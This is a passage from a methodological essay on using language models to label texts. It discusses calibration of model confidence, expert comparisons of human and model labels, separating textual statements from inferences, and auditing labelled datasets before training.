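An annotation project can avoid the confusion by asking two questions:

- Is this label true of the person or situation?
- Does the text support this label?

For "depressed" on the choir post, an annotator might reasonably answer "perhaps 20%" to the first question and "no" to the second, which asks whether the text establishes the label. The second answer can also be uncertain, as it is for the *Leitkultur* comment, and the annotator can then give a probability for it too. Records or self-reports can serve as reference labels for the first probability, but the second needs labels from people who judge only what the text establishes.

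It isn't clear how well models can separate their confidence that an answer is correct from other judgements about it. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had four models recommend items from catalogues of films, toys and local businesses and state their confidence in each. Many recommendations were not in the catalogue, but the models' confidence hardly reflected this. Ravikumar suggests that the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the item was in the catalogue. With a prompt that focused on the catalogue, Llama's average confidence on local businesses rose from 75% to 86%, while Claude's fell from 67% to 53%, although both models recommended more real businesses. A more precise question may help, but the answers still need checking.

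Lee's experiment suggests one reason to ask a model directly whether the text supports an inference. In 15 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the exam answers to writers, sometimes explaining that age or gender cannot reliably be inferred from an anonymous writing sample. That is a sensible answer to the question about support, but a model cannot express it by attaching a percentage to "17-year-old".

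### An expert who did not know who had coded what

Measuring how well a model's confidence matches the textual support for its labels requires good reference labels, which human coders do not always provide. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) asked an expert to compare human and model labels without knowing which were which.

The texts were 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI service. The codebook had 72 codes for topics like grading, lesson planning and special education, and a message could receive any number of them. Three people with backgrounds in education coded the messages after three rounds of practice and discussion. Five models received the same codebook, with definitions that the human coders had written: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4o.

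Liu and colleagues first compared the codes in the usual way, dividing the number of codes that two annotators shared on a message by the number that at least one of them had used. A score of 1 meant identical sets and 0 meant no overlap. Human coders averaged about 0.52 with each other but 0.30 with the models. Most researchers would conclude that the models had done worse.

The expert, a researcher with a doctorate in education and experience as a schoolteacher, had taken no part in the coding. For each of 855 comparisons, the expert saw a message with two sets of codes in random order and chose the better set, or judged both or neither adequate. In 555 comparisons, one set came from a person and the other from a model. In 210, both came from models, and in 85, both came from people. The remaining five comparisons covered rare codes.

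The expert had a preference in 515 comparisons between people and models, and chose the human set in 265 of them (51.5%). The difference from an even split could easily be chance. Results varied widely by model. In these comparisons, the expert preferred Claude Opus to the human coders 58.8% of the time, Gemini 57.8% and GPT-5.5 49.1%, but GPT-4o only 39.8% and Claude Haiku 37.3%. Only the results for GPT-4o and Haiku differed significantly from an even split.

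Liu and colleagues then looked at codes that appeared in only one of the two sets. The table shows how often the expert sided with the set that contained the code.

| Code | When a person applied it | When a model applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered scaffolding (support for pupils at different levels) | 86% | 27% |
| Generating end-of-unit assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Multimedia use for instruction | 71% | 35% |
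| Special education plans | 64% | 64% |
| Research and source analysis | 33% | 62% |
| Entire lesson planning | 32% | 56% |
| English language skills | 30% | 61% |
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |

The models seem to have overreached on the first three codes. According to Liu and colleagues, these codes require recognising a teaching purpose that the message does not state, and the models applied them too readily. But the expert usually approved when people applied the same codes, so the purpose was sometimes clear enough from context. A rule against all inference would have removed those good labels too.

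The last four codes show the opposite problem. The human coders agreed fairly well on lesson planning and English skills, but the expert thought they used both codes too narrowly. Treating the coders' labels as the reference would have penalised models for finding instances the coders had missed.

These percentages are rough. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases, and a percentage based on 18 cases has a standard error of about 12 points. The expert also judged which whole set of codes was better, rather than whether the text supported each code, so a good code could lose because a bad one accompanied it. A second expert might have disagreed. Even so, the study gives good reason to doubt that agreement with human coders is enough to judge a model or its confidence.

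The models' confidence scores covered very different ranges. The table below compares them with how often the human coders had applied the same code.

| Model | Range of stated confidence | Agreement with human coders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Used low and high values | Rose steadily from 17% in the lowest bin to 83% at 90% confidence or above |
| GPT-4o | Never above 90% | Rose from 27% to 64% in its top bin, 80–90% |
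| Gemini 3.5 Flash | At least 70% for more than nine in ten labels | Nearly flat between 50% and 90% confidence, higher only above that |

Accepting only labels with at least 90% confidence would work tolerably for Claude Opus but would leave no labels from GPT-4o. For Gemini, raising the threshold from 60% to 80% would help very little. Agreement among the five models was also informative, though even unanimous labels often differed from people's. People had applied the same code in 12% of cases where only one model used it and 63% where all five did.

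These confidence results treat the human coders' labels as correct, although the expert had found the coders no better than the models overall. Some of the models' confident labels that count as mistakes may therefore have been right. Liu and colleagues don't report how confidence relates to the expert's preferences, which would have been a better test.

### Overconfident on one task, underconfident on another

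Language models seem to be overconfident on average, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that states about the same confidence regardless of difficulty would produce this pattern.

In Ravikumar's tests of four models on three catalogues, the models' average confidence in their recommendations stayed between 67% and 86%. On films, 97% to 99% of the recommendations existed in the catalogue, so every model was underconfident. On toys, only 39% to 51% existed, and the same models were overconfident by 24 to 43 points. Discarding the least confident recommendations lowered the share of non-existent items by at most 1.65 points, because the confidence scores barely separated real items from invented ones.

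Models that are now outdated gave a similar result on medical questions. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, which were three versions each of 655 originals. Average confidence was 76.1% when the models were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. GPT-4o had one of the larger gaps, averaging 64% when right and 59% when wrong.

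The weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B answered 46% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of about 76%, while GPT-4o answered 74% correctly with an average confidence of 63%. Someone choosing between the two by stated confidence would have picked the less accurate model.

Newer models can be better calibrated. Ibrahim and Zaki compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy against human reference labels on 15 annotation tasks, such as detecting humour, misinformation and political ideology. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.066 to 0.075, which is low for stated confidence. GPT-5.6 Luna's was 0.333. On a typical task, Luna reported at least 90% confidence on about 86% of the texts and was right on about 64% of those.

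Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.063 on features of Indian English dialect, where they had expected it to do badly, but 0.538 on empathy in peer-support conversations. Its confidence was at least 90% on 78% of the empathy texts, but it labeled only 38% of those correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on all the empathy texts.

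This result matters for labeling emotions or intentions, but it may reflect the codebook as much as the model. None of the language models did well on empathy either, with a best macro F1 of 31. An older, much smaller model trained on human labels had reached 72, so the human labels followed some pattern in the texts that the instructions didn't convey. A model can confidently apply the everyday meaning of "empathy" when the dataset uses a different one.

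In Lee's experiment on judging writers' ages, three models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to be more confident when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and 23% accuracy in the basic test, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with only 67% confidence. These results show that sending only low-confidence labels for review could mean checking correct labels and missing incorrect ones. They can't be used to estimate how often models misjudge age in ordinary writing, because Lee used only three texts and chose them because the teenager wrote formally and the oldest writer casually, against the usual stereotype.

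### Keeping the full probabilities

A dataset usually records only the most likely label. If a model gives "opinion" a probability of 51% for one sentence and 99% for another, both are labelled "opinion". In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether keeping the probabilities improves later analysis. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for probabilities on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then ran analyses such as estimating how the share of hate speech differed between websites.

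Without any human correction, the probabilities gave more accurate estimates than the single labels in only five of nine comparisons. Wang and Li then added human labels for a random sample. For each text *i*, the corrected value is

corrected value = *g*_i + (*S*_i / *π*_i) × (*Y*_i − *g*_i)

where *g*_i is the model's probability for a category, *Y*_i is 1 if people chose that category and 0 otherwise, *S*_i is 1 if the text is in the human sample, and *π*_i is its chance of selection. If people check one text in ten, each difference they find counts ten times, to represent the nine texts that nobody checked. On average, this removes the model's bias relative to the human labels, even when its probabilities are badly calibrated.

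With this correction, using the probabilities instead of the single labels reduced the error in all nine comparisons, by 3% to 21%. With a more elaborate method that learns from the human sample how to adjust the model's output, the reduction was only 0.6% to 4%. That gain is modest, but the probabilities take almost no space to store.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested several corrections of this kind, including one that uses the model's confidence, on earlier models. The corrections brought false discoveries down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Wang and Li also point out that a correction cannot remove errors that the human labels share.

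An annotator model can't use probabilities to report a lack of evidence unless it has a "cannot determine" option, and the same is true of Xia and colleagues' lists of candidate labels. If the probabilities of "depressed" and "not depressed" must add up to 100%, an even split might mean that the text contains conflicting evidence or none at all.

### Recalibration on a held-out set

When a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low, researchers can correct it afterwards. They have people label some texts that weren't used to develop the prompt, then compare the model's confidence with how often its labels match the human ones. The simplest correction is a lookup table. If labels at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the researchers replace 95% with 80%.

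Temperature scaling does this with a single number, *T*. For a yes-or-no label with probability *p*, the corrected probability *p*′ satisfies

log(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = (1 / *T*) × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Researchers choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the held-out labels. A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. With *T* = 2.12, 99% becomes 90%, 95% becomes 80%, and 60% becomes 55%.

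Temperature scaling can matter when researchers combine several models, because an overconfident model would otherwise have too much influence. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which scaling each model separately before combining them cut calibration error by 46%. But scaling leaves yes-or-no labels in the same order of confidence, so it cannot help separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones if the model is equally confident in both.

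Recalibration also assumes that new texts resemble the held-out ones. Suppose an annotator model attaches 95% confidence to every label. The text supports its labels on 98% of posts that discuss the author's health and on none of the posts that are silent about it. If a tenth of the held-out posts are silent, about 88% of all the labels have support (0.9 × 0.98), so the researchers correct 95% to 88%. They then apply the annotator to another forum, where half the posts are silent. Only 49% of the labels there have support, so the corrected confidence is 39 points too high, even though the annotator performs the same as before on each kind of post.

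Ravikumar's results suggest that a correction fitted to one kind of real data could do badly on another. A correction fitted to the film recommendations would raise the models' confidence to nearly 100%, which would make the error worse on toys, where they were already overconfident. A correction fitted to short posts would also fail on long ones if models behave like Oskamp's judges, who grew more confident as they read more without becoming much more accurate.

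A new prompt, a new model version or a switch to batches like the one Reiter and colleagues tested can also make a correction outdated.

Ibrahim and Zaki recommend having people label a small set of texts for each concept before relying on a confidence threshold. But a small set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 80 of 100 checked labels at a given confidence are right, the true share could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%. A random sample of 100 posts from a forum where one in twenty posts is silent would also contain only about five silent posts, too few to show how the annotator behaves on them.

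## Labelling rules that keep statements and inferences apart

Labelling rules change what the annotator has to consider and write down when choosing a label, whereas recalibration corrects the confidence attached to the label afterwards. Psychologists have tried several such rules on people. Like people, models tend to be overconfident (in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, they were on average 88% sure and 79% correct), so the same rules are worth trying on them, although their overconfidence may have different causes.

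### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for reasons that support their answer and neglect reasons against it. Volunteers answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave the probability that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both options before answering. The table covers the 68 people who completed the task properly.

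| | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 72.0% | 62.9% | 9.1 points |
| After listing reasons | 69.7% | 66.9% | 2.8 points |

More than half of the improvement came from better answers, although the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant on its own.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons. Writing one reason in favour of the answer had almost no effect (overconfidence went from 9.8 points to 9.4). Writing one reason against it improved calibration significantly, reducing the average squared gap between stated probability and share correct from 0.015 to 0.009. People who wrote one reason of each kind did not improve significantly. This surprised Koriat and colleagues, who noticed that the contrary reasons in this group often only qualified the supporting ones.

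People had trouble giving contrary reasons. Of the 66 asked for one, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. People also gave little weight to the objections they did write. In the first experiment, confidence in an answer correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for it, and at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. Asking for contrary reasons seems to have lowered confidence generally, without lowering it most where the objections were strongest.

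Asking the annotator to "justify your label" would therefore probably do little, because the annotator would be giving reasons it already had. It is better to ask what else could explain the text.

### Contrary reasons from language models

Researchers have tried similar instructions on models, though not for labelling traits in text. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models reviewed finished programming work and estimated the chance that it had succeeded. Telling them to search for bugs before estimating reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. The chance that a success received higher confidence than a failure rose from 55% to 64% for Claude but stayed at about 55% for GPT. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

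*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that models usually become 10 to 11 points more confident of winning as a debate goes on. When they were also prompted to consider why their opponent could win, their confidence rose by only about 3 points.

Models can also overreact to contrary evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) compares models' confidence with that of an ideal reasoner. Models that could see their own earlier answer were overconfident by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. After advice that opposed their answer, models were underconfident by 0.25 to 0.31, depending on whether they could see that answer. The advice came from outside, and a model may respond differently to an objection it wrote itself. Still, requiring an annotator to give rival explanations could make it abandon grounded labels,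 so a project has to test this requirement on texts that do support a label.

Thinking longer about a label does not replace looking for evidence against it. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models more overconfident, while letting them search for evidence raised their accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Koriat and colleagues concluded that extra effort does little to help people unless they use it to find contradicting reasons. An annotator should not use a search engine to decide what a post says, so the nearest equivalent is to reread the post for anything that counts against the label.

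### Explicit criteria and structured interviews

Psychiatrists adopted explicit criteria and structured interviews largely because two clinicians could see the same patient and reach different diagnoses. In a structured interview, clinicians ask every patient the same questions, so they have the same information. They then use explicit criteria, such as the DSM-5 list of nine symptoms, to decide on a diagnosis. Both methods generally make diagnoses more consistent.

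A diagnosis can be consistent without being valid. Suppose that a manual for the Draw-A-Person test instructed psychologists to record "suspicious" whenever the eyes are more than a certain width. Psychologists would measure the eyes and agree, so kappa would be close to 1, but the label would still be no evidence of suspiciousness. A codebook can also build in overreach. If it defines "depressed" as "the author has given up an activity", every annotator will give the choir post that label. The criteria therefore have to specify what the text must state, and the label's name must describe no more than that.

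Detailed definitions help language models match reference labels, as He, Brandt and colleagues found, but we can't tell from a better match whether the definitions were sound.

The structured interview transfers less well. An interviewer who hears about choir can ask how long this has been going on and whether the patient still enjoys other things. An annotator has only the post, which usually doesn't contain the answers. The interview's fixed list is still useful, because gaps are harder to overlook when eight entries read "not mentioned" beside one possible symptom than when the annotator has only a general impression of sadness.

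### Combining evidence by a fixed rule

Dawes, Faust and Meehl, in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), compare clinicians who weigh information in their heads with a formula that combines the same information based on known outcomes. By 1954, about 20 studies had compared the two, and the formula had equalled or beaten the clinicians in every one. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Paul Meehl refers to a review of 136 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinicians.

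A formula gives the same output for the same inputs, and its confidence doesn't rise because the details make a good story. But applying it doesn't verify the inputs. In one early comparison, the "facts" entered into the equation were clinicians' impressions. The equation still predicted better than the clinicians did, which is enough if the goal is prediction. An annotation project also has to keep statements and inferences apart, and a formula applied to inferred labels will produce another inferred label.

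The annotator should therefore record each symptom separately, with its evidence, and leave the combination to software. Ignoring duration and impairment, DSM-5 requires five of nine symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. If each symptom is marked present, absent or not mentioned, the rule is:

- "meets the criteria" if at least five are present, including a core symptom
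- "does not meet the criteria" if at least five are absent, since no more than four can then be present, or if both core symptoms are absent
- "cannot determine" in every other case

The choir post has at most one symptom present and none stated to be absent, so the result is "cannot determine". A rule that counted "not mentioned" as "absent" would return "does not meet the criteria", but the post supports that conclusion no better than it supports "depressed".

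This arrangement also limits the effect of assumptions about which traits go together, because the annotator doesn't start with an overall judgment that could influence the rest. Berman and Kenny found such assumptions in human raters, but there is still no evidence that the arrangement reduces overreach in annotator models.

### The rules in one record

The table sets out seven rules and the evidence for each. Most of them change what the annotator writes down for each text.

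| Rule | Evidence from people | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quote a passage for every substantive label | One supporting reason did not improve calibration | Tested on contracts: labels became checkable but no more accurate |
| Keep statements and inferences in separate fields | Annotators can make a similar distinction fairly consistently | Only proposed |
| Name the assumption behind each inference | Only proposed | Only proposed |
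| Give a rival explanation | Contrary reasons improved calibration | Tested on code review and debate, not on text labels |
| Allow "cannot determine" without penalty | Only proposed | A bonus for specific labels increased unsupported ones |
| Mask identity cues that the task does not need | Only proposed | Tested on invented notes, where it removed remembered labels |
| Combine symptoms by a fixed rule | Formulas usually matched or beat clinicians | Only proposed |

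Abstention carries a penalty whenever the prompt, the payment or the scoring treats it as a failure. For example, Wang and Song offered a bonus only for specific labels, and GPT-5.6 Luna abstained less often. An accuracy score that counts every "cannot determine" as an error similarly gives whoever chooses the prompt a reason to favour one that produces fewer abstentions. Recording why the annotator abstained also helps, since a post that doesn't address the question needs different treatment from an ambiguous one like the *Leitkultur* comment.

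Masking applies only to cues that are irrelevant to the codebook, such as an author's name when the question is whether a post reports insomnia.

The next table shows the record for the choir post, "I've stopped going to choir. Can't be bothered lately." The middle column contains what a typical dataset would keep.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name | Visible to the annotator | Masked |
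| Label for "depressed" | Yes | Cannot determine |
| Reason for abstaining | – | The post mentions too few symptoms |
| Statements | – | Has stopped attending choir; reports not being bothered lately |
| Passages | – | "I've stopped going to choir"; "Can't be bothered lately" |
| Symptoms | – | Loss of interest: possible. Other eight: not mentioned |
| Inference | – | The author may be depressed |
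| Assumption | – | The loss of interest extends beyond choir, has lasted for weeks and comes with other symptoms |
| Rival explanation | – | A new conductor, night shifts, or boredom with the music |
| Probability that the inference is true | – | 20% |

The inference stays in the record, but in its own field, so nobody can mistake it for something the author wrote. A student model trained on the label field would learn to abstain on posts like this one. A crisis service could still search the inference field for posts that need a second look, without training a classifier to label people who leave choirs as depressed.

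The fields must also stay separate later on. *MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of Chinese social media posts in which 21 trained annotators marked 38 symptoms and 12 kinds of life event. For each symptom or event, they recorded whether the post mentioned it and, if so, whether it clearly applied to the post's author at the time. When two annotators agreed that a post mentioned something, they also agreed fairly well on whether it applied to the author (average kappa 0.72).

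Jin and colleagues then merged the two positive values because they wanted their classifiers to detect any mention. For depressed mood this made little difference, since 2,249 of 2,645 mentions applied to the writer. For impulsivity, only 107 of 282 did, and for legal trouble only 35 of 224. Jin and colleagues use the classifiers only to describe large groups and warn against reading the results as diagnoses. But a reader could easily take a column headed "impulsivity" to describe the writers.

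### Quotations that do not support the label

A required quotation is a supporting reason, and giving supporting reasons did not improve calibration in Koriat and colleagues' second experiment. Evidence from contracts suggests that requiring quotations does little to improve models' accuracy either.

In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models 123 contracts and 17 fixed statements. For each of the 2,091 pairs, the model had to decide whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it, and quote its evidence word for word. The researchers compared the quotations with passages people had marked. The last two columns cover the 1,188 pairs that had such passages.

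| Model | Correct verdicts | All quotations word for word | Overlap with human evidence (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 48.7% | 0.493 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 0.625 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 70.9% | 0.594 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.7% | 59.7% | 0.493 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on human verdicts | 89.6% | 72.9% | 0.564 |

Of the four models without extra training, GPT-5.2 gave the most correct verdicts but the fewest exact quotations, so a project that chose its annotator by accuracy would have picked the one whose evidence is hardest to check.

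These figures make the quotations look somewhat worse than they were. A wrong answer of "not mentioned" with no quotation also lowers the word-for-word score. Many of the other failures were small alterations, and each version of Qwen produced only three or four quotations that the researchers could not locate at all. Quoting fewer passages also lowers the overlap score, even though one good passage is often enough to support a label. People had marked about two passages per pair, while Qwen usually quoted one. The untrained version found only 35% of the passages people had marked, but 83% of the passages it cited matched the human evidence.

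The pairs in which the contract did not mention the matter are more worrying, because they resemble silent texts. Untrained Qwen labelled only 59% of them correctly, although its instructions required evidence for any other verdict. In most of the rest, it labelled the statement as supported or contradicted by the contract. Its overall accuracy was 74.7% when quotations were required and 75.3% when they were not, so the requirement did not make its labelling noticeably more careful.

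Nayakanti and colleagues trained Qwen on 6,477 human verdicts, without showing it any evidence chosen by humans. It then recognised 89.5% of the pairs in which the contract did not address the statement, and its quotations also improved. They trained the model only once, on one set of contracts with the same 17 statements, so it may have learned which statements contracts usually leave out. Even so, good examples of "not mentioned" seem to have helped more than an instruction to quote.

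Software can prevent altered quotations by numbering each sentence of a source, so that the model cites numbers instead of copying text. *RIGOURATE* (2026) does this when checking scientific claims against the papers they come from. An annotator could cite sentences 1 and 2 of the choir post in the same way.

But neither method ensures that the passage supports the label. For example, an annotator could accurately quote "Can't be bothered lately" as evidence for the label "depressed". Khan and colleagues found the same weakness in their system for inferring age and sex, which sometimes cited posts that didn't support its answers, even when the answers were correct. Quotations are useful mainly because they let a reviewer check one sentence instead of reading the whole text and guessing what the annotator had in mind.

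### Explanations that hide the assumption

A written explanation can present an inference as something the text states. When GPT-5.6 Luna gave Sheryl Crow's occupation as entertainment, its reasoning included "Sheryl Crow is identified as an entertainer", but the text mentioned only long walks and a vegetable garden. A reviewer skimming the explanation could take it for a summary of the text. A field for the supporting passage would have exposed the problem, because the text has none.

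Longer explanations may also make the labels worse. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text, such as extracting diagnoses from patient records. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, 82 of the models scored lower. The loss was small for the best models (3.5 points for GPT-4o) and larger for weak ones. It was also smaller when the reasoning covered more of the medical concepts in the text, which modestly supports tying explanations to particular passages. These models are now old, and many newer ones reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks for it.

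Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The assumption field has the same problem, because a model could label the choir post by word association and then supply a plausible assumption about loss of interest.

The field is still useful in that case, provided nobody reads it as an account of how the annotator chose the label. However the annotator arrived at "depressed", the label is true only if the post's author has lost interest in more than choir, and a reader can see that the post doesn't establish this. The field fails when the annotator names a harmless assumption and omits the doubtful one, for example by writing only that the author is sincere.

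### What a rule of explicit evidence loses

MATCHA also shows the drawback of a stricter policy of recording no inferences. Its posts come from Weibo, a Chinese social network with communities devoted to particular disorders. Joining a depression community does not show that someone is depressed, so Jin and colleagues had a Qwen3 model search the posts for explicit evidence. A post counted if the author reported a diagnosis, prescribed medication, treatment or hospitalisation for the disorder, or plainly stated that they had it. For autism and attention-deficit disorder, reports about a family member also counted.

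The prompt told the model not to assume an illness that the post did not confirm. Its examples of posts to reject included one about headaches and frequent crying and another whose writer strongly suspected they had the disorder. The model returned only 1 or 0, without quoting any of the post, so anyone who doubts a label has to reread the whole post.

Three researchers checked 100 posts that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, without seeing its answers.

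| | Researchers found explicit evidence | Researchers found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model accepted the post | 88 | 12 |
| Model rejected the post | 18 | 82 |

Precision was 88.0%, and recall was 83.0% (88 of 106). The researchers agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.75. Precision and recall measure how well the labels follow the rule for posts, not whether the people who wrote them have the disorder.

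The 12 false positives were mostly educational posts or posts aimed at carers, especially about autism. The 18 false negatives more often involved indirect references to the author, passing mentions of medication, and family reports. The researchers judged that those 18 posts did meet the rule, so the model had applied it too literally.

The recall figure is probably too high, because half of the audited posts were ones the model had accepted. Suppose the model accepts 100 of every 1,000 posts in the full collection. At the audited rates, 88 of those would be correct, and 162 of the 900 rejected posts (18%) should have been accepted. Recall would then be 88 out of 250, or about 35%. Jin and colleagues don't report the share of posts accepted, but only 9% to 29% of the users in each community had any accepted posts, so the share was probably well below half. Precision doesn't depend on this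 share, as long as the accepted posts in the audit were typical of all those the model accepted.

Mistakes can also build up when one post is enough to label a person. If the model wrongly accepted 1% of irrelevant posts, an account with three such posts would have a 3% chance of a false label, and an account with 50 would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). In the autism community, labelled users averaged 50 posts and the others about three. Parents who often write about an autistic child would explain much of that difference, but the labelled users could also include busy accounts that publish advice.

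The rule deliberately excludes other losses, so they don't appear in the audit. Rejecting someone who describes months of insomnia and despair but names no diagnosis counts as correct. Jin and colleagues offer some evidence that ordinary posts contain relevant signals. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish members of the disorder communities from other Weibo users by the posts on their personal pages. Fewer than 5% of those posts named a disorder or used clinical terms. The average F1 was 0.842, and masking those words lowered it only to 0.833.

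This result shows that a strict rule discards information that a study of groups could use, but it does not justify labelling individual posts. The classifiers saw each person's collected posts, often dozens, and predicted who had joined a community, not who was ill. Jin and colleagues had also found the comparison group by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping", so some of the difference between the groups may be due to topic.

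The losses are probably uneven, because people who fear stigma may avoid naming a diagnosis. A dataset built on explicit disclosure will therefore over-represent those who talk about their illness openly. A post that reads only "Back at the hospital on Thursday, same as every month" could come from a patient, a nurse or a visitor. Under MATCHA's rule it would probably get a 0, the same label as a post unrelated to illness. In the longer record, the label would be "cannot determine" and the inference would be "may be receiving treatment", with the sentence beside it, so a researcher interested in hidden illness could still find the post.

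## Auditing a labelled dataset before training

Separate fields for statements and inferences make each label easier to check, but they don't show how many labels would fail the check. An audit estimates that number before anyone trains a model on the data. It can run in six steps:

1. Fix the codebook, the prompt and the model.
2. Draw a separate random sample from each type of label, divided by how much evidence the text offers.
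3. Add silent texts, for which the valid label is known.
4. Have people judge what each text supports, without seeing the model's label.
5. Compare the model's confidence with those judgments.
6. Accept the labels, repair them or leave them out, using a limit set in advance.

Researchers have tried versions of each step, but no published study appears to have carried out the whole sequence on a training set, so the sequence is a proposal.

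### The closest published audit

Tai and Li (2026) come closest to such an audit in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. They run a model on a development sample, find the categories with the worst scores and read five to ten texts for each common mistake. For each text, they decide whether the model, the reference label or the codebook is at fault. They rewrite a codebook entry only if the same faulty clause explains most of the mistakes they read, and then test the new wording on other texts.

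One of their codebooks sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types, including "other". Llama-3.3-70B labelled 30% of the "other" reports as assassinations. The codebook had encouraged this because, although it defined assassination as deliberate targeting, a clarification extended the label to any body found "with bullet wounds or other marks of violence". An annotator who followed that clause would record a motive that the report might not mention. Tai and Li added a requirement that the report indicate that someone had singled out the victim, and they clarified when "other" applies. On 1,045 new reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535.

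They left another weak category, government attacks on civilians, unchanged. The model found only 46% of these attacks, but near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels, so better wording would not have solved the problem.

A repair may also suit only one model. In a codebook about who takes credit for European summits, a revision designed for Gemma-4-31B raised that model's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. Developers who switch models should therefore repeat the audit.

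Tai and Li's reviewers saw the model's label, which can sway their judgment. The study did not include silent texts or student models. As Tai and Li acknowledge, a higher F1 shows only that the model reproduces the reference labels better.

### Why the model and prompt come first

If developers keep changing the prompt until the audit gives a good result, that result is weak evidence of how well the model will label new texts. Baumann and colleagues measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social science tasks, with five to seven prompts for each task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared each conclusion with the one reached using human labels.

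GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time. The smallest Llama model's labels did so 50% of the time, hardly better than random labels (53%). Each figure is the average of two error rates, one for false findings and one for real differences that the labels missed or reversed. For GPT-4o, these rates were 26% and 36%.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the model and prompt. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, some combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could invent or hide a difference in about 70% of cases.

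Some of these errors are less serious than they seem. A change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. A second team of human coders would probably have changed some borderline results too. The models tested are also old. But a reversal counted only if both results were significant, and GPT-4o still reversed about 4% of the real differences.

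More recent work also finds large effects. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues' analysis of 14 published studies, in which the choice of model sometimes reversed the statistical significance of a result. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted the labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Reiter and colleagues found that estimates of offensive language and hate speech varied by almost 6 points across task designs when models did the labelling, compared with about 3 points across five versions of the task when people did it.

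The choice of annotating model and prompt determines what the student model learns, even though a training set doesn't test a hypothesis. Developers should record every model and prompt they try, choose one combination before drawing the audit sample, and audit texts they did not use to develop the prompt. Kotte recommends comparing at least two combinations before reporting how common a label is.

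An annotator can also change after the audit. In *OLAF*, Imran and Zaman (2026) suggest keeping 50 to 100 texts with expert labels and running the annotator on them again whenever the model, prompt or settings change. They have not tested this, and such a small set would detect only large changes. If an update made a model overreach on 2% of texts, a set of 50 would have a 36% chance of containing no example of the new error (0.98⁵⁰).

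### An average that hides the problem

Suppose an annotator model has produced 10,000 labels about the writers of posts and marked each label as grounded or inferred. The table shows how many labels have no support in the text, a number the developers don't yet know.

| Marked as | Labels | Unsupported | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Inferred | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
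| All labels | 10,000 | 680 | 6.8% |

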